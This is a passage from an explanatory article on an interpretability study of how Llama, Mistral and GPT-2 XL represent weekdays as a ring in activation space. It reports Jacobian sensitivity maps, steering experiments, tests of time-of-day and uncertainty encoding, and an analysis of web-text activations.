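Earlier studies found that activations from real text often lie in regions where a small change has little effect on later layers, with sharp boundaries between these regions. Gupta and colleagues used this pattern to test whether points in the gaps of the weekday ring resemble activations the model normally produces.

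They measured sensitivity with the *Jacobian*, which in Llama is a 4,096-by-4,096 table of rates of change. Each entry shows how fast one number in the layer-28 activation at the full stop changes when one number in the layer-2 activation at the weekday changes slightly. The table's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures sensitivity without favouring any direction.

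They calculated this norm at 56 angles around the ring and at 17 distances from its centre, from zero to 1.6 times the ring's radius. The map had seven minima, one at each day. Regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel, hence the paper's title.

The norm combines every direction, so Gupta and colleagues also measured some directions separately. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was between days than at the days themselves.

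| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large numbers in the first row are another measure of the same steps, since a model that sorts activations into seven categories will respond most strongly near the boundaries between them. The other rows are a better test of whether the gaps lie outside the model's normal range, and their differences are modest in Llama and Mistral and absent in GPT-2 XL. The map is therefore strong evidence that later layers sort the ring into seven categories, but much weaker evidence that the gaps are outside the normal range. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows what causes these regions of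 low sensitivity, or whether they reliably mark normal activations.

The names of the days amplify the seven-peak pattern but do not fully explain it. Their scores change a great deal as the activation goes around the ring, even when their probabilities are tiny. Gupta and colleagues therefore removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a space in front) from the output and measured the change again. The change was much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens also showed the peaks, and the tokens with the strongest sevenfold pattern were unrelated to weekdays.

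Another objection is that the spline may take the wrong route. If the model's own path from Monday to Tuesday ran through different activations, the high sensitivity along the spline would be an artifact of the interpolation. The spokes make this less likely for paths close to the ring's plane, because the gaps were also more sensitive at other distances from the centre. The test could still miss a path that left the plane between the days. Gupta and colleagues accept this limitation but point out that anyone who steers along a fitted curve faces the same problem.

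### What time is it on the ring?

To follow up the "very early" result, Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "It was 3pm on Monday." with 22 different hours and all seven days, and recorded the activation at the day's token. Most of the variation due to the hour lay along the first principal component, while the weekday ring lay in the plane of the second and third. The main hour direction was at 88 degrees to this plane, and 99.8% of the variation among the averages for different hours lay outside it.

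The remaining 0.2% shifted the days in the way Engels and colleagues had seen, with early hours moving an activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. If the hours of a day filled the ring evenly, times close to midnight would be about 26 degrees from the middle of the day's range.

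Words unrelated to time caused shifts of similar size, even though a word like "dusty" in "It was notably dusty on Monday" should not move Monday towards another day. The small shifts for early and late hours may therefore carry no information about time, although their consistent direction is a reason not to dismiss them on size alone.

A causal test gives a clearer answer. Gupta and colleagues used 84 prompts that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They added up the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time, such as "7pm" and "19:00", and calculated the average hour that the model predicted. They then steered the activation at "Wednesday" in three ways, using changes of equal size:

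- Moving it up to halfway along the ring towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.
- Moving it in a random direction at right angles to the ring changed the hour by less than 0.03 hours.
- Moving it along the difference between late and early times, after removing the part that runs along the ring, made the hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

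The researchers chose the third direction for its link with time, so it was bound to have an advantage. They included it to show that a change of this size at this token can affect the predicted hour, which makes the ring's lack of effect convincing. They also repeated the test in layers 2 to 28, so the result doesn't depend on one unlucky choice of layer.

### Undecided between Monday and Wednesday

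The gaps might instead represent doubt about which day is meant. If so, an activation for "either Monday or Tuesday" would lie between the two days. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The prompts covered every pair of days at five levels, from "always" on the first day and "never" on the second to the reverse. They recorded the activation at the final full stop after layer 28.

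As the wording became more balanced between the two days, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring instead of around it. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than for prompts that expressed certainty. When the wording favoured the second day, 76% to 95% of the activations lined up with that day and moved outwards again as the wording favoured it more strongly. Prompts that used percentages, odds or other expressions of doubt gave a similar pattern.

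Averages would be misleading here. Suppose half the activations for an even split between Monday and Wednesday lie at Monday and half at Wednesday. Their average lies in the direction of Tuesday, at 62% of the ring's radius, even though the model never represented Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues avoided this error by averaging the two groups separately.

The plots are clearest for days two or three apart, where the activations form two clusters and leave the arc between them mostly empty. For neighbouring days, the clusters are too close to tell apart. The numerical evidence for clustering is also weaker than the visual evidence. The activations were about 0.2 days from the nearest spoke whether the prompt was certain or balanced. If this figure is an average, it isn't far below the 0.25 days expected for activations spread evenly around the ring.

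The full stop is a reasonable place to look for uncertainty between two days, because the model has processed both by then. But in ordinary text, the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its radius at tokens after the weekday, and the day becomes hard to read there, so the full stop may carry only weak information about either day. The experiment is evidence against the arc representing uncertainty at this token, but it doesn't show where the model does represent it.

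Wurgaft and colleagues studied a different kind of uncertainty by asking Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days to a weekday. The model became less sure of its answers as the number of days grew. When they grouped the answers by the size of the number added, each group formed its own ring, and the rings were stacked into something like a curved cylinder. Steering around a ring in the first three groups still moved the answer through the days in order, but the probability was spread more widely for larger numbers. The arc between two days did not measure the model's uncertainty in either experiment.

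### Weekdays in ordinary web text

The tests covered only two things the gaps might represent, time and uncertainty. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large set of web pages. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended with the name of a day. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the ring's plane at layer 28 and the other 32,799 to see where the activations fell.

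At first, many activations appeared to lie in the gaps between days, because activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart.

The preceding text might cause this scatter by shifting all seven days in the same direction, or by rotating the ring, which would move each day towards the next. To separate these effects, Gupta and colleagues replaced the final day of every excerpt with each of the other six. This gave them seven activations for each preceding text, and they subtracted the average of the seven from each one.

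Subtracting the average removes a shift of the whole ring but not a rotation. For example, if the phrase "late on" rotated every day 20 degrees towards the next, the average of the seven would stay at the centre, and subtracting it would leave all seven 20 degrees out of place. After the subtraction, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 and the points gathered into seven clusters in line with the days, so most of the apparent movement into the gaps was the whole ring shifting.

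Activations typically lie about 0.23 from the center of their day's cluster, and the midpoint between two days is about twice that far from either center. A few activations may still reach the midpoint, but no common kind of context in the excerpts seems to put them there. Unlike the steering experiments, this one doesn't use artificial points on a spline, although six of the seven versions of each excerpt contain a day that the original writer did not choose. It describes the ring at layer 28, while the steps came from steering at layer 2, so it can't show that the gaps are empty throughout the network.

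The choice of concept limits all of these results. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the representation of weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are exactly seven, each with its own name. They leave colours, which vary continuously, for future work. A curve through the centroids for years, dates or character counts could have meaningful points between the named values even if the weekday ring does not.
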